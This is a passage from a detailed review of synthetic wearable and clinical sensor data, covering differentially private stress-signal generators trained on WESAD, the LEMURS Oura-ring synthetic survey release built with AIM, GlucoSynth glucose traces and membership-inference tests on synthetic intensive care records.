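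The researchers left out one volunteer, trained the generator and the stress detector on the other 14, and scored the detector on the person left out. They did this for all 15 volunteers and repeated the whole procedure ten times. This design is stricter than that of many of the identification studies, which included the same people in both training and testing.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100. Each is the best result from three neural networks and, where synthetic data were used, from either 15 or 100 synthetic people.

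| Noise in training | Real data only | Synthetic data only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| ε = 10 | 73.2 | 88.0 | 73.7 |
| ε = 1 | 71.8 | 85.4 | 75.8 |
| ε = 0.1 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 73.9 |

Without noise, synthetic data appear to beat the real data they came from, partly because the generators trained on overlapping windows, which doubled their examples, while the detectors trained on real data got only windows that didn't overlap. With one of the three networks, training on 15 synthetic people gave a score of 88.5 and training on the 15 real ones gave 88.0, a negligible difference. Gil-Martin and colleagues had also reached 92.6 on real WESAD data prepared differently. Synthetic data alone fell about a point short of that score, and synthetic and real data together beat it by less than half a point.

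### Where the noise goes

Training a detector privately on real recordings requires adding noise to its updates. With fewer than 500 training windows, two of the three networks failed. One scored 46 at ε = 10, about what a detector would get by labeling every minute stressful, and below 30 at the two stricter privacy settings.

With synthetic data, developers add the noise while training the generator. They can then train any detector on the output in the normal way, because differential privacy also covers later uses of that output. If they add the real windows back in, those windows need protection too, so the detector has to train with noise again. This is why the scores for "both" fall almost to the level of real data alone.

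The 12-to-15-point advantage of synthetic data under noise is therefore partly due to how poorly private training on real data worked. One network scored exactly 71.70 in five private settings that included real data, across three noise levels, so it probably gave much the same answers each time. A better method of private training on real data might close much of the gap. The comparison with real data and no noise is more informative. Training on synthetic data at ε = 0.1 gave a score about four points lower.

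The signals lost more quality than the scores suggest. Lange and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real windows from synthetic ones, so 50 percent accuracy would mean it couldn't tell them apart. It was right 61 percent of the time for the conditional GAN without noise, and 59 percent for unseen real windows. For the private versions, it was right 93 percent of the time at ε = 10, 77 percent at ε = 1 and 75 percent at ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell as ε decreased and noise increased, although more noise should make synthetic data easier to spot, so chance differences between training runs may matter as much as the noise.

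The noise also changed the correlations between signals. At ε = 10 and ε = 1, the generator kept the link between skin conductance and stress but made pulse correlate with the other signals much more strongly than it does in real people. At ε = 0.1, it lost the conductance link and tied stress to movement and temperature instead. It is unclear how a detector trained on those signals could still score 84.2 on real people, and the researchers don't explain it. They warn that the private data may be too inaccurate for uses other than stress detection, such as clinical analysis.

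### One minute protected, or one person

The ε in the table applies to a single 60-second window, and for one window ε = 0.1 is a very strong guarantee. Lange and colleagues set δ, the small extra allowance in the formula, to 0.001. With these values, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of the windows outside the training data can correctly flag at most 1.2 percent of the windows in it.

But each volunteer contributed about 35 windows. Applying the limit 35 times over raises ε to 3.5. It also raises δ to

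0.001 × (1 + e^0.1 + e^0.2 + … + e^3.4) ≈ 0.3.

An attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of outsiders could then detect up to 64 percent of the participants. At ε = 1 per window, the same calculation gives no limit. The 64 percent is an upper limit, and a real attack might detect almost nobody, but the team didn't try one. The noise calculation also covers only the training, not the earlier step in which the team rescaled the signals using the lowest and highest real values. Stadler and colleagues traced most of a leak in hospital data to a similar step.

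*Synthetic Health Sensor Data From Wearables With Stress Labels* (2024), also published by the Leipzig researchers, contains two files of 10,000 synthetic people each. They generated the data with the conditional GAN and DoppelGANger, the two generators they had trained without noise. WESAD is already public, so its volunteers lose little privacy. But a hospital that used the same method on private recordings would be publishing data with no formal privacy protection.

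A set of 10,000 synthetic people is also less varied than 10,000 real people would be. In their study of identification attacks, Lange and colleagues found that synthetic people from both generators differed from one another much less than the 15 volunteers did. They saw this as a harder test for their attack, but it is a defect in data for training a detector. The likely cause is that the generator produces one minute at a time and receives only a label. Each synthetic person is therefore a collection of about 36 unconnected minutes, and these collections look much alike. The researchers also tested only whether their attack could tell synthetic people apart, not whether the files expose any of the 15 volunteers.

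### Six generators and full heartbeats

In *Challenges and Limitations in the Synthetic Generation of mHealth Sensor Data*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2025) set a harder task for generators of mobile health (mHealth) data. Each generator had to produce ECG and skin conductance together, in ten-second windows with 100 or 128 readings a second. Each signal had at least 1,000 values per window, compared with 60 in the Leipzig study, so the generators also had to reproduce the shape of each heartbeat.

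The study used three datasets. WESAD has 15 people. SWELL has 25 people doing office work, sometimes under time pressure or with interruptions. CASE has 30 people who used a joystick to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Four of the six generators were GANs (TimeGAN, Pulse2Pulse, WaveGAN* and TTS-CGAN), and the other two, BioDiffusion and SSSD, were diffusion models.

TimeGAN produced nothing usable on any dataset. The table shows how the other generators' data changed a detector's AUROC (in points out of 100) on the two stress datasets, compared with training on real data alone. "Replacing" means training only on synthetic data, and "Adding" means training on both real and synthetic data. All the figures are averages over six types of detector, and the "Adding" figures are also averaged over three ways of mixing the data.

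| Generator | WESAD, replacing | WESAD, adding | SWELL, replacing | SWELL, adding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioDiffusion | −3.5 | +2.5 | −6.2 | +3.1 |
| TTS-CGAN | −21.4 | +0.2 | −9.3 | +1.5 |
| SSSD | −13.5 | −2.3 | −15.4 | −3.2 |
| WaveGAN* | −22.5 | −2.0 | −16.0 | +0.9 |
| Pulse2Pulse | −25.8 | −0.7 | −14.6 | +1.1 |

Replacing real data with synthetic data made detection worse in every case. BioDiffusion came closest to matching real data, losing only 0.7 points on CASE. Adding its synthetic data to the real data improved detection by two or three points, while the other generators produced tiny gains or small losses.

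The test probably favored synthetic data. Di Martino and Delmastro describe keeping the class proportions the same in each split, but they don't mention keeping each person's windows in the same split. They also appear to have trained the generators on the whole real dataset, including windows later used for testing. This makes the large losses more convincing and BioDiffusion's small losses less convincing.

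### How the signals went wrong

Generating both ECG and skin conductance well was difficult. The TTS-CGAN settings that produced the best ECG on WESAD produced poor skin conductance, and vice versa. Even BioDiffusion produced less realistic ECG than skin conductance, which changes slowly and is easier to imitate. Classifiers could tell its ECG from real ECG about 78 percent of the time on WESAD and 89 percent on SWELL, compared with 67 and 66 percent for skin conductance.

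Synthetic signals can also be realistic individually but unrealistic in combination. Suppose a real recording has 30 stressful minutes, in which heart rate and skin conductance are both high, and 70 calm ones. In 20 of the calm minutes the wearer is climbing stairs and only her heart rate is high. In another 20 she is in a warm room and only her skin conductance is high, so both signals are high only during stress. If a generator reproduces each signal correctly for each label but pairs them at random, about six calm minutes will also have both signals high (20 × 20 / 70). A detector trained on this data would learn that about one in six minutes with both signals high is calm.

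Di Martino and Delmastro list poor agreement between signals as one of the main weaknesses of current generators, but they score the quality of ECG and skin conductance separately. Their evidence for disagreement is therefore indirect: the signals were uneven in quality, and detectors that used both did worse. The Leipzig team's comparison of correlations is a more direct check, though it uses only one value per second.

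Another problem was keeping a pattern going over time. TimeGAN concentrates on the step from one reading to the next, which suits smoothly changing signals but not a 1,000-reading window containing about ten heartbeats. BioDiffusion and TTS-CGAN followed the timing best. Both use attention, which compares distant parts of a sequence directly but requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence's length. A ten-second window has a million pairs of readings, while an hour at the same rate would have about 130 billion. Developers can shorten the sequence by grouping readings, but this loses some detail.

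Skin conductance drifts over minutes, and a raised heart rate means something different if it has lasted all afternoon. A detector trained on separate ten-second windows can't learn these longer patterns, however realistic each window is. The Leipzig windows were six times longer but did not preserve the heartbeats.

Some generators also failed to produce signals for the "no stress" label. When Di Martino and Delmastro trained Pulse2Pulse and WaveGAN* on signals in their original units, both produced only a few repetitive patterns for that label, a failure called mode collapse. Rescaling the signals to a common range solved this on WESAD, but the generated calm ECGs still failed on SWELL. A detector trained on such data would have no usable examples of a calm heart, so it could easily raise frequent false alarms.

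Even a generator that learns WESAD's "stress" label perfectly will produce the signals of someone taking a laboratory stress test, which may differ from those of a nurse during a stressful shift.

Simple similarity measures missed much of the difference in how well synthetic signals could replace real ones. Di Martino and Delmastro compared summary figures such as the mean and spread on WESAD, and found that TTS-CGAN and BioDiffusion were nearly the same distance from real ECGs. But replacing real data with TTS-CGAN's output lowered performance by 21.4 points, compared with 3.5 for BioDiffusion's.

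### Adding and replacing

Many positive results for synthetic sensor data come from adding it to real data. *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee, 2026), a review of 256 studies, distinguishes augmentation, which adds synthetic examples to help train a model, from controlled synthesis, where the generated signal itself must credibly express a particular condition. The review treats controlled synthesis as the stronger claim.

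Adding synthetic data to real data makes most sense for rare conditions. Bao and colleagues give the example of PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECG recordings, of which only 27 are labelled as supraventricular tachycardia, a type of abnormally fast heartbeat. A few hundred plausible variations could help a model recognise the condition. They add no new patients, but they can stop the model from memorising the 27 recordings. If some of the variations are poor, the real recordings limit the damage.

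Adding synthetic signals to real recordings does not by itself improve privacy, because the developer still needs the real recordings and the finished model has still learned from them. A result that depends on having those recordings doesn't help an outside laboratory that can't get them.

A hospital that wants to share a synthetic file and keep the original private needs synthetic data that can fully replace the real data. Any faults in the generator then carry over to the detector, with no real data to correct them. The evidence that replacement works for stress signals comes from two studies. One had favourable results but used heavily simplified signals. The other was less favourable, with only one of six generators coming close to real data on all three datasets.

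### What 15 people can show

In the Leipzig study, volunteer 17 was one of the two hardest to classify. The detector scored 53.6 on this volunteer after training on real data and 91.4 after training on synthetic data without noise. With private synthetic data, it scored 65.2 at ε = 10, 43.0 at ε = 1 and 83.3 at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε means more noise, which should not improve the score, yet the noisiest data gave the best of these three results. When one person's score moves by 40 points, the average over 15 people moves by 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between several of the methods in the study. Repeating the procedure ten times averages out random variation in training, but not the variation that comes from testing on only 15 people.

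*Decision-Level Fusion for Robust Wearable Affect Recognition* (2026) notes that applying a detector trained on some WESAD volunteers to others remains hard because bodies respond differently. Most of the volunteers were young men, so the dataset can't show how well either kind of training would work for a woman of 70 or someone taking medicine that slows the heart. A generator trained on this dataset can't supply the responses of such people because it has no examples of them.

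The small number of participants is an even bigger problem for privacy. Each of the 14 people in a training run supplies about 7 percent of the data, so a generator could easily memorise them. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) explains that an overfitted generator produces too many records close to its training examples, and that an attacker can use those clusters to tell whose data it was trained on. Lange and colleagues say that leaving one person out of each run reduced the risk of overfitting. This tests whether the detector works on someone new, but it can't show whether the generator copied the other 14 people.

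Di Martino and Delmastro did not evaluate privacy because they assumed that signal waveforms alone were unlikely to reveal a person's identity. The ECG studies give good reason to doubt this, since researchers who had named ECGs for comparison recognised most people from eight-second segments. BioDiffusion most needs a test for copying because its synthetic signals came closest to real data.

### Longer records in 2026

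Newer projects produce much longer records, mostly for a different purpose. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes 30 days of wearable data for 10,000 invented people. The developers use the data to test software that answers questions about health records. They chose synthetic data partly for privacy reasons, and they state that the records don't reproduce real physiological patterns and can't support clinical conclusions.

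*Affective Agent* (2026) uses synthetic signals from several sensors to train a small model that decides when a wearable should step in to help its wearer. Its developers add gaps, poor skin contact and movement errors, and aim for signals that are plausible in daily life rather than ones that match any dataset. *BioSync* (2026) combines several sensors into one measure. Its researchers drew summary features from a statistical distribution they had specified themselves, and they say they assumed the distribution was realistic without validating it.

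None of these three projects produces data meant to represent a particular group of real people. Membership inference is therefore much less of a concern, but the data also can't replace a study's data. For example, a model that learned how sleep relates to heart rate from *BioSync*'s features would have learned a relationship that the researchers built into them.

*ESL-Bench* (2026), another test set for health software, builds its long records from events, each with a set effect on the measurements over time. Its developers chose this method partly because the problem of keeping long records coherent is still unsolved for synthetic data written by language models. They also note that membership inference attacks have succeeded against synthetic health data, and that most evaluations look at whole populations instead of individual records.

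Bao and colleagues sort methods for judging synthetic signals into five groups: similarity, overall distribution, physiological validity, usefulness, and robustness on new data. They give privacy restrictions as one reason for generating signals, but none of the five groups measures privacy. A generator that reproduced a volunteer's ECG exactly would do very well on the first four.

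## A public synthetic release from Oura rings: the LEMURS study

A team at the University of Vermont made synthetic versions of data from about 600 students who wore Oura rings, a much larger group than the 15 volunteers behind the synthetic stress signals. The team checked whether a published finding still held in the synthetic data, ran privacy attacks and put one synthetic file online. Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) first reported the work in a July preprint, *Aim High, Stay Private*. Ghasemizade, Lovato and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the journal JAMIA Open in April 2026.

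### From nights of recording to weekly rows

The Lived Experiences Measured Using Rings Study (LEMURS) began in autumn 2022 with first-year students at the university. They wore the rings, which record pulse, movement and skin temperature, and answered weekly questionnaires.

Bloomfield, Fudolig and colleagues (2024) summarised the recordings by week in *Predicting stress in first-year college students using sleep data from wearable devices*. They used only the longest sleep of each night, excluding naps. For each week with at least three nights of data, they calculated the minimum, the maximum and several points in between for measures such as hours of sleep, resting heart rate and breathing rate. They enrolled 603 students and analysed 525, who contributed 3,112 student-weeks between October and December 2022.

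The questionnaire included the Perceived Stress Scale, which has ten questions and gives a score from 0 to 40. After adjusting for gender and the week of the semester, the researchers found that each extra hour of average nightly sleep was associated with a stress score 0.877 points lower. The standard error was 0.138, so the true figure is probably between about 0.6 and 1.1.

The privacy team used two tables from this study. The ring table has 19 columns, nearly all of them ring measurements, plus the stress score. The survey table has 108 columns on subjects such as anxiety, caffeine, friends and time outdoors. Each row in both tables covers one student for one week, and a code links the rows that belong to the same student.

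The team worried that some combinations of answers could single out students from minority groups. Of the 525 students in the earlier analysis, 33 were transgender or nonbinary and 65 were not white.

### Linking two tables from one study

To show that removing names wasn't enough, the team tried to match rows in the ring table to rows in the survey table without using the codes. Two rows could match only if they had the same week and stress score. The software then compared the sleep the ring had measured with the sleep the student had reported. A difference of up to half an hour counted as a perfect match, and a difference of one hour scored about 0.67.

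This linked four pairs of rows. The journal version gives the result as "four out of 100" without explaining what the 100 refers to. Four of the 3,112 rows that Bloomfield and colleagues analysed would be 0.13 percent.

A low count is expected from single rows. The earlier analysis had about 520 rows a week, with an average stress score of about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 28 students would share a score of 16 in a given week, while a score of 38 would usually belong to one student at most. So the students this method can single out are mostly those under unusually high or low stress.

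Both tables came from the same students and questionnaire, so the week and stress score matched exactly. An outsider would rarely have a named student's stress score for a particular week. The team treats the survey table as the attacker's second record, but that table has no names either. The paper's main text doesn't report checking the four pairs against the study's codes to see whether they were correct.

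The team also entered seven hours, students' average sleep, for one software setting, which is puzzling because the difference between two sleep times doesn't depend on the average. If the software used seven hours as the expected difference, it would have favoured the wrong rows.

However, a real attacker could combine a student's rows, because they share a code, and few students would match each other's stress scores for six weeks in a row. The count of four is therefore a poor measure of the risk and could be too high or too low.

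The test still illustrates the risk of publishing several tables from one study. Bloomfield and colleagues had already published de-identified data with their paper, after removing anything that might breach their ethics board's confidentiality rules, and the privacy team describes the ring table as published through that paper. If the university also released the real survey table, someone could link a student's anxiety answers to her heart rate. A synthetic survey table makes this much harder because none of its rows belongs to a real student, though the ring data that people have already downloaded can't be withdrawn.

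### How AIM builds a synthetic table

The team's main generator was AIM (Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism), which McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *AIM*. It is one of the generators that draw records to fit noisy counts from small tables of columns. The user supplies a workload, a list of the column combinations that matter most, which is usually every pair of columns.

1. AIM measures each column by itself, with noise, and builds a first model that treats the columns as unrelated.
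2. It compares the model with the real data and picks a small table that the model gets badly wrong. The choice is partly random, because an exact choice would reveal something about the real data.
3. It measures that table, adds noise to every count and refits the model to everything measured so far.
4. If the new table changed the model very little, AIM halves the noise for the next round, which uses up the privacy budget faster.
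5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then draws synthetic rows from the final model.

By default, about 10 percent of the budget goes on choosing tables and 90 percent on measuring them.

The rule for choosing is AIM's main improvement on earlier methods. Leaving aside a weight for how relevant a table is to the workload, each table's score is

(current error of the model) − √(2/π) × σ × (number of cells in the table),

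where σ is the size of the noise and the second term is the error that the noise itself would cause. Suppose σ is 10. A table of sleep (short or long) against stress (low or high) has four cells, so the noise would cause an error of about 32. If the model's counts for that table are wrong by 120 in total, measuring it should remove about 88 of the error. A table with 50 cells would gain an error of about 399 from the noise. If the model is wrong by only 300 there, measuring the table would make things worse, and AIM should leave it alone.

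AIM can also calculate an upper bound on the error in each table of the workload without using more of the privacy budget. These bounds would help users of a synthetic file judge which relationships to trust.

### AIM against two other generators

The team compared AIM with MST and PATECTGAN. MST also measures pairs of columns, but it chooses all of them before measuring any and can't adapt to a workload. PATECTGAN is a differentially private GAN. According to the preprint, such neural networks take a lot of computation to train and work less well on small datasets.

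The team made ten synthetic versions of both tables with each generator at each of seven values of ε from 1 to 100. It then compared each pair of columns in the real data with the same pair in the synthetic data. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic proportions, and the L2 error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The table shows the averages at ε = 5.

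| | AIM | MST | PATECTGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring table, L1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| Ring table, L2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Survey table, L1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Survey table, L2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

AIM performed best of the three on the survey table, though only barely better than MST. On the ring table, PATECTGAN had by far the lowest L2 error at every value of ε. The team chose AIM because it wanted to release the larger survey table.

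The ring figures are hard to interpret. The L1 error between two sets of proportions is 2 when they don't overlap at all, so an error of 1.80 means that the real and synthetic proportions overlapped by only about 10 percent, compared with 81 percent for the survey table. AIM's L1 error on the ring table barely fell, from 1.81 at ε = 1 to 1.80 at ε = 100, so noise can't be the main cause. Ring measurements such as average heart rate take many values that seldom repeat exactly, and a comparison of exact values would count even close values as mismatches. PATECTGAN's low L2 error may mean only that it spread its rows thinly over many values.

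The team used only AIM for the rest of its analysis, so it is unknown whether PATECTGAN would have preserved the link between sleep and stress any better.

### What survived at each value of ε

The team then tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from the synthetic data. It used a random forest on the survey table to predict stress scores from the 12 answers most closely related to stress, including anxiety scores and hours of sleep. It measured the model's performance with R², the share of the variation in stress scores that the model explains.

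On the ring data, the team repeated the analysis by Bloomfield and colleagues with a slightly different sleep measure, hours above or below each student's own average. In the real data, each extra hour of sleep was associated with a stress score 0.89 points lower, and each additional week with a score 0.33 points lower. The table gives the journal version's averages over ten synthetic datasets, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

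| ε | R², survey table | Stress per extra hour of sleep | Stress per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.71 | −0.89 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.32 ± 0.15 | −0.01 ± 0.23 | −0.06 ± 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | −0.11 ± 0.22 | −0.04 ± 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | −0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.15 ± 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | −0.56 ± 0.29 | −0.10 ± 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | −0.59 ± 0.23 | −0.30 ± 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | −0.59 ± 0.14 | −0.44 ± 0.25 |
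| 100 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | −0.60 ± 0.17 | −0.33 ± 0.15 |

For the survey result, R² was 0.64 at ε = 5, or 90 percent of the figure from real data, and larger privacy budgets added little. But the team doesn't report whether it used real students to test the models trained on synthetic data. If it used synthetic rows instead, the R² shows that the synthetic answers are consistent with one another, which is weaker evidence than accurate predictions about real people.

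The synthetic data reproduced the main finding from the rings much less accurately. At ε = 5, the link between sleep and stress kept its direction but lost 63 percent of its strength, so a university relying on the synthetic ring data would greatly underestimate it. The preprint had reported nearly the same loss, from −0.897 on real data to −0.316, and called the result a reasonable compromise. The "high utility" in the title fits the survey table but not this result.

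It might also get no clear answer, because with a standard deviation of 0.25, one synthetic dataset could easily show a link of −0.08 and the next −0.58. The preprint used one dataset for each ε, and at ε = 20 that dataset gave −0.944, very close to the real figure. The average of ten datasets at ε = 20 was −0.59, so the earlier result was probably luck.

Even at ε = 100, where the noise is very small, a third of the effect was missing. A likely reason is that AIM draws every row separately from its model, while the analysis compares each student's weeks with her own average. AIM treats the code that groups rows into students as one more column to imitate, so a synthetic student is probably a collection of largely unrelated weeks. The synthetic people in the Leipzig stress data had the same defect, because they consisted of unconnected minutes.

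The team also mapped the correlations between columns and judged that the survey maps at ε = 5 and ε = 10 looked most like the map of the real data. It used the dataset with the lowest errors out of the ten at each ε, so the maps show AIM's best results rather than typical ones.

### A week protected, or a student

The ε of 5 applies to one row, or one student's week. McKenna and colleagues defined AIM's guarantee for tables in which each record describes a different individual, but LEMURS students have several rows each. The journal version lists this as a limitation and states that the method does not formally protect all of a participant's data taken together. The preprint's list of limitations omits this.

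In the earlier analysis, each student contributed about six weeks of data, with one row per week. A guarantee of ε = 5 per row becomes only ε = 30 for a student with six rows, which in practice does not limit what the release could reveal about them. Even for a single week, ε = 5 is a weak guarantee.

To protect a whole student at ε = 5 with the same method, the team would have to protect each row at about ε = 0.83. Even at ε = 1, the R² fell to 0.32 and the link between sleep and stress disappeared. The team could instead put all of a student's weeks into one row, but six weeks of the survey would make 648 columns for only about 600 students.

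The way the team chose the public file weakens the privacy guarantee a little further. Ghasemizade, Lovato and colleagues (2026), who posted the file as *Data from: Aim high, stay private*, generated ten files at ε = 5 and released the one with the lowest errors. They measured these errors against the real data, so the real records influenced the choice. The privacy budget for the ten runs adds up to 50, not counting the comparison. The practical effect is probably small because the ten files had almost identical errors, but strictly, ε = 5 applies only to a single run that the team would have published whatever its errors.

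### Attacks that found nothing

The team also tested the synthetic data with a membership inference attack based on the distance from a target's row to the closest synthetic row. The attacker had a random half of the real data to practice on.

In the preprint, the targets were the eight rows from the linkage test, four from each table, and the synthetic data were generated at ε = 10. The attack did slightly better than guessing on one row, worse on another, and about the same on the rest. The team argued that if the attack failed at ε = 10, ε = 5 was a fairly conservative choice. The journal version used ten random rows from each table at ε = 5, with 200 synthetic datasets per target, and the attack again had no consistent success.

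The test may have been unable to find a leak, because the attacker needs to compare against a generator trained without the target. Both versions describe a single generator trained on the full table, and the journal version adds that the team sampled from it repeatedly without retraining. Every synthetic dataset would then come from a generator trained on the target's data, and the attack would do no better than guessing however much the generator leaked. The description also mentions datasets that exclude the target, so the team may have done more than it reports. As described, the result is very weak evidence of privacy.

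Distance to the closest row is also a poor way to attack AIM, because AIM preserves relationships within small groups of columns instead of whole rows of 108 answers. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses knowledge of which generator produced the data. Against MST, PrivBayes and a similar third generator, it was more accurate than other leading attacks and far faster. *TAMIS* (2025) introduced an attack on MST and PrivBayes that does as well or better and requires the attacker to know less. These tests did not include AIM, but AIM and MST use the same method to build a model from noisy tables. A similar attack that retrained the generator and targeted all of a student's records would be a much stronger test of the LEMURS data.

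Ghasemizade has since worked on a stronger attack on published tables of counts, described in a paper under review at a journal. Small groups can remain exposed to this attack under the privacy budgets of recent census-style releases. Those budgets are much looser than ε = 5 for one row, so the result doesn't show that the LEMURS file leaks, but it suggests that a new test should include students from small groups.

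### What the public file contains

The file the team posted on 17 April 2026 is a synthetic version of the survey table and contains no ring measurements. Its sleep-hours column is modeled on the students' own estimates, and the ring appears only in questions about its use, such as how often students took it off or whether they used the app's meditation feature. The team removed written answers because the generators work only with numbers. The release includes a codebook and a general description, but not the error bounds that AIM can calculate.

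The description says the guarantee at ε = 5 prevents anyone from reliably re-identifying an individual record, even with other data. The mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong, and the description doesn't mention that the protection applies to single weeks. The description groups the columns by subject, and none of the groups covers gender or race. Leaving out gender and race would protect the students the team was most worried about, but it would also prevent the research on minority groups that the preprint gave as a reason for sharing.

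The file could be useful for teaching, for writing analysis code before applying for the real data, or for finding relationships between survey answers to check in real students. It can't replace sensor streams for training AI. A week of heart rate recorded once a minute has 10,080 values, while the private ring table reduces everything the ring measured in a week to fewer than 19 values. Detecting sleep stages or irregular heartbeats requires the signal within each night, which the study averaged away before AIM processed any data.

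## Synthetic glucose traces and hospital vital signs

The LEMURS team reduced each week of ring data to a few averages before generating synthetic data. Two other projects generated full synthetic recordings, one from glucose monitor data and one from intensive care data. The glucose project used differential privacy, which limits what any attacker can learn. The hospital project had no such limit, so its researchers attacked their own synthetic data and treated the failure of those attacks as evidence of safety.

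### Learning the shape of a day's glucose

Lamp, Derdzinski and colleagues (2023) built *GlucoSynth*, which generates synthetic readings from continuous glucose monitors. They used 1.2 million traces that customers of Dexcom, which makes these monitors, recorded in 2022. The researchers, several of whom worked for Dexcom, say the customers consented to this use. Each trace runs from midnight to midnight, with a reading every five minutes, or 288 in all.

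A glucose reading often depends more on a meal an hour ago than on the previous few readings. GlucoSynth's developers found that earlier generators, which mostly learned how one reading follows another, produced traces no human body could. GlucoSynth therefore also learns which events follow which. It cuts each day into six four-hour pieces, called motifs, because a meal affects glucose within about four hours. Two pieces count as the same motif if none of their 48 corresponding readings differ by more than 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

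For each motif, a small neural network learns how well the earlier motifs in a day predict it. This produces a table of scores from 0 (no help) to 1 (the strongest link). Suppose there were only three motifs: a flat line at 110 mg/dL, a climb from 110 to 220, and a fall from 220 to 110. The fall often comes after the climb, so the pair gets a high score. A flat line at 110 straight after the climb would mean glucose halved in five minutes, so this pair scores near 0.

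The rest of GlucoSynth is a GAN. During training, the software builds the same kind of table from each batch of synthetic traces and penalises the generator when it differs from the real one. A generator that joins the climb to the flat line is therefore penalised, even though each piece looks realistic by itself. Other penalties apply to the change from one reading to the next, and to the average and spread of the readings.

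Lamp and colleagues' full list has 5,977,610 motifs, partly because the same lunch eaten half an hour later gives 48 different readings, and so a different motif. A table of every pair would have about 36 trillion cells, and the researchers don't explain how they trained a model of that size.

### What the noise cost

To protect privacy, the team trained the GAN's four networks with noise, giving each a quarter of the privacy budget. For the motif table, it split another 1.2 million traces from different patients into separate groups and built one table from each group without noise, so a single trace could affect only one of these tables. It then added noise when combining them.

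To test utility, the researchers trained a glucose-forecasting model on synthetic traces and scored it on real ones. They sorted the forecasts with the Clarke error grid, a standard safety check for diabetes devices. An "accurate" forecast is within 20 percent of the real value, and a "missed" one predicts a safe level when the real level is too high or too low. The table shows percentages, and its last row has the strongest protection.

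| | Time below 70 mg/dL | Real motifs that appear in the synthetic data | Accurate forecasts | Missed highs and lows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real traces | 1.58 | – | – | – |
| No noise | 1.54 | 53.4 | 96.4 | 0.02 |
| ε = 10 | 1.54 | 16.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| ε = 1 | 1.51 | 14.5 | 86.2 | 1.6 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.26 | 8.3 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| ε = 0.01 | 1.33 | 1.0 | 85.8 | 1.7 |

The synthetic traces preserved averages well. Real patients spent 60.3 percent of the time in the recommended range, and the synthetic figure stayed between 60.1 and 61.8 percent at every ε. But the traces quickly lost variety as ε fell. At ε = 0.01, every synthetic motif matched one from held-out real traces, but together they covered only 1 percent of the real motifs because the generator was repeating a few common shapes.

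In the synthetic traces, time spent with dangerously low glucose fell by a fifth at ε = 0.1. Low glucose is important for insulin pump design but rare in the data, so a developer who checked only the averages could miss the problem.

The forecasts got worse as soon as the team added any noise, but adding more made little further difference. Even at ε = 100, which gives almost no privacy protection, only 86.4 percent were accurate. Private training also caps each trace's influence at every ε, which may explain much of the loss. Missed highs and lows became about 100 times as common. A device that made a forecast with every reading would miss about five highs or lows a day, instead of one every three weeks.

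GlucoSynth still did far better than the older private generators. One of them, RGAN, produced almost flat traces, with a variance of 53 to 90 compared with 2,833 in real patients. Forecasting models trained on traces from three generators with no privacy protection were accurate 74 to 82 percent of the time, less often than those trained on GlucoSynth traces at its strictest privacy setting. The paper gives no score for a forecasting model trained on real traces, so the total accuracy lost by using synthetic ones is unknown.

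Lamp and colleagues had far more data than most studies could collect. They say that splitting it into two sets helped their results and that others may not have enough traces to do the same. The LEMURS ring table had about 3,100 rows, and the link between sleep and stress nearly vanished in it at ε = 1.

### What the guarantee covers

GlucoSynth's ε guarantee covers a single trace, and Lamp and colleagues assume that each person contributed only one. They drew 100,000 traces from each month of the year and don't describe checking whether the same customer appeared in more than one month. Someone with a trace in all twelve months would have only the weaker guarantee of 12ε.

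To publish a year of each participant's days with this method and protect the whole year at ε = 1, researchers would have to protect each day at about ε = 0.0027. That is stricter than the smallest value the team tested, at which 99 percent of real motifs had already disappeared. The synthetic days are also unconnected, so they can't show how exercise on one day affects glucose the next.

The GlucoSynth team set δ, the small extra allowance in the formula, to 0.0005. Software that published each real trace with a probability of 0.0005 would meet that limit, and from 1.2 million traces it would publish about 600. GlucoSynth doesn't work this way, but a good choice of δ should rule such methods out. Adams and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of patients. Dividing one by the number of traces here would give a δ about 600 times smaller than GlucoSynth's.

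The guarantee also assumes that the list of motifs reveals nothing about the patients. Lamp and colleagues first define the list as every four-hour piece in the traces, but in an appendix they assume a list of all possible pieces, made separately from the training data. Their list of six million can't include every possible piece, because 48 readings would allow about 140 trillion even if each reading could only rise or fall by a fixed amount.

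A list taken from a public dataset would be harmless, but the guarantee would not cover one taken from the Dexcom patients' data, like the settings behind the leak that Stadler and colleagues found. A membership inference test could help show whether this matters for GlucoSynth, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Attacking synthetic intensive care records

In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, published in February 2026, a Berlin team trained generators without differential privacy on MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified American hospital records. Each training example covered the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay, with a value every ten minutes for nine measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and glucose.

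The researchers tested four generators. GHOSTS is a GAN for irregular hospital measurements, and Diffusion-TS is a diffusion model. HALO, like a language model, predicts a record piece by piece. KoVAE compresses each hospital stay into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it from them. The researchers trained each generator on between 25 and 21,057 stays, produced 20,000 synthetic stays each time, and ran nine membership inference attacks on them.

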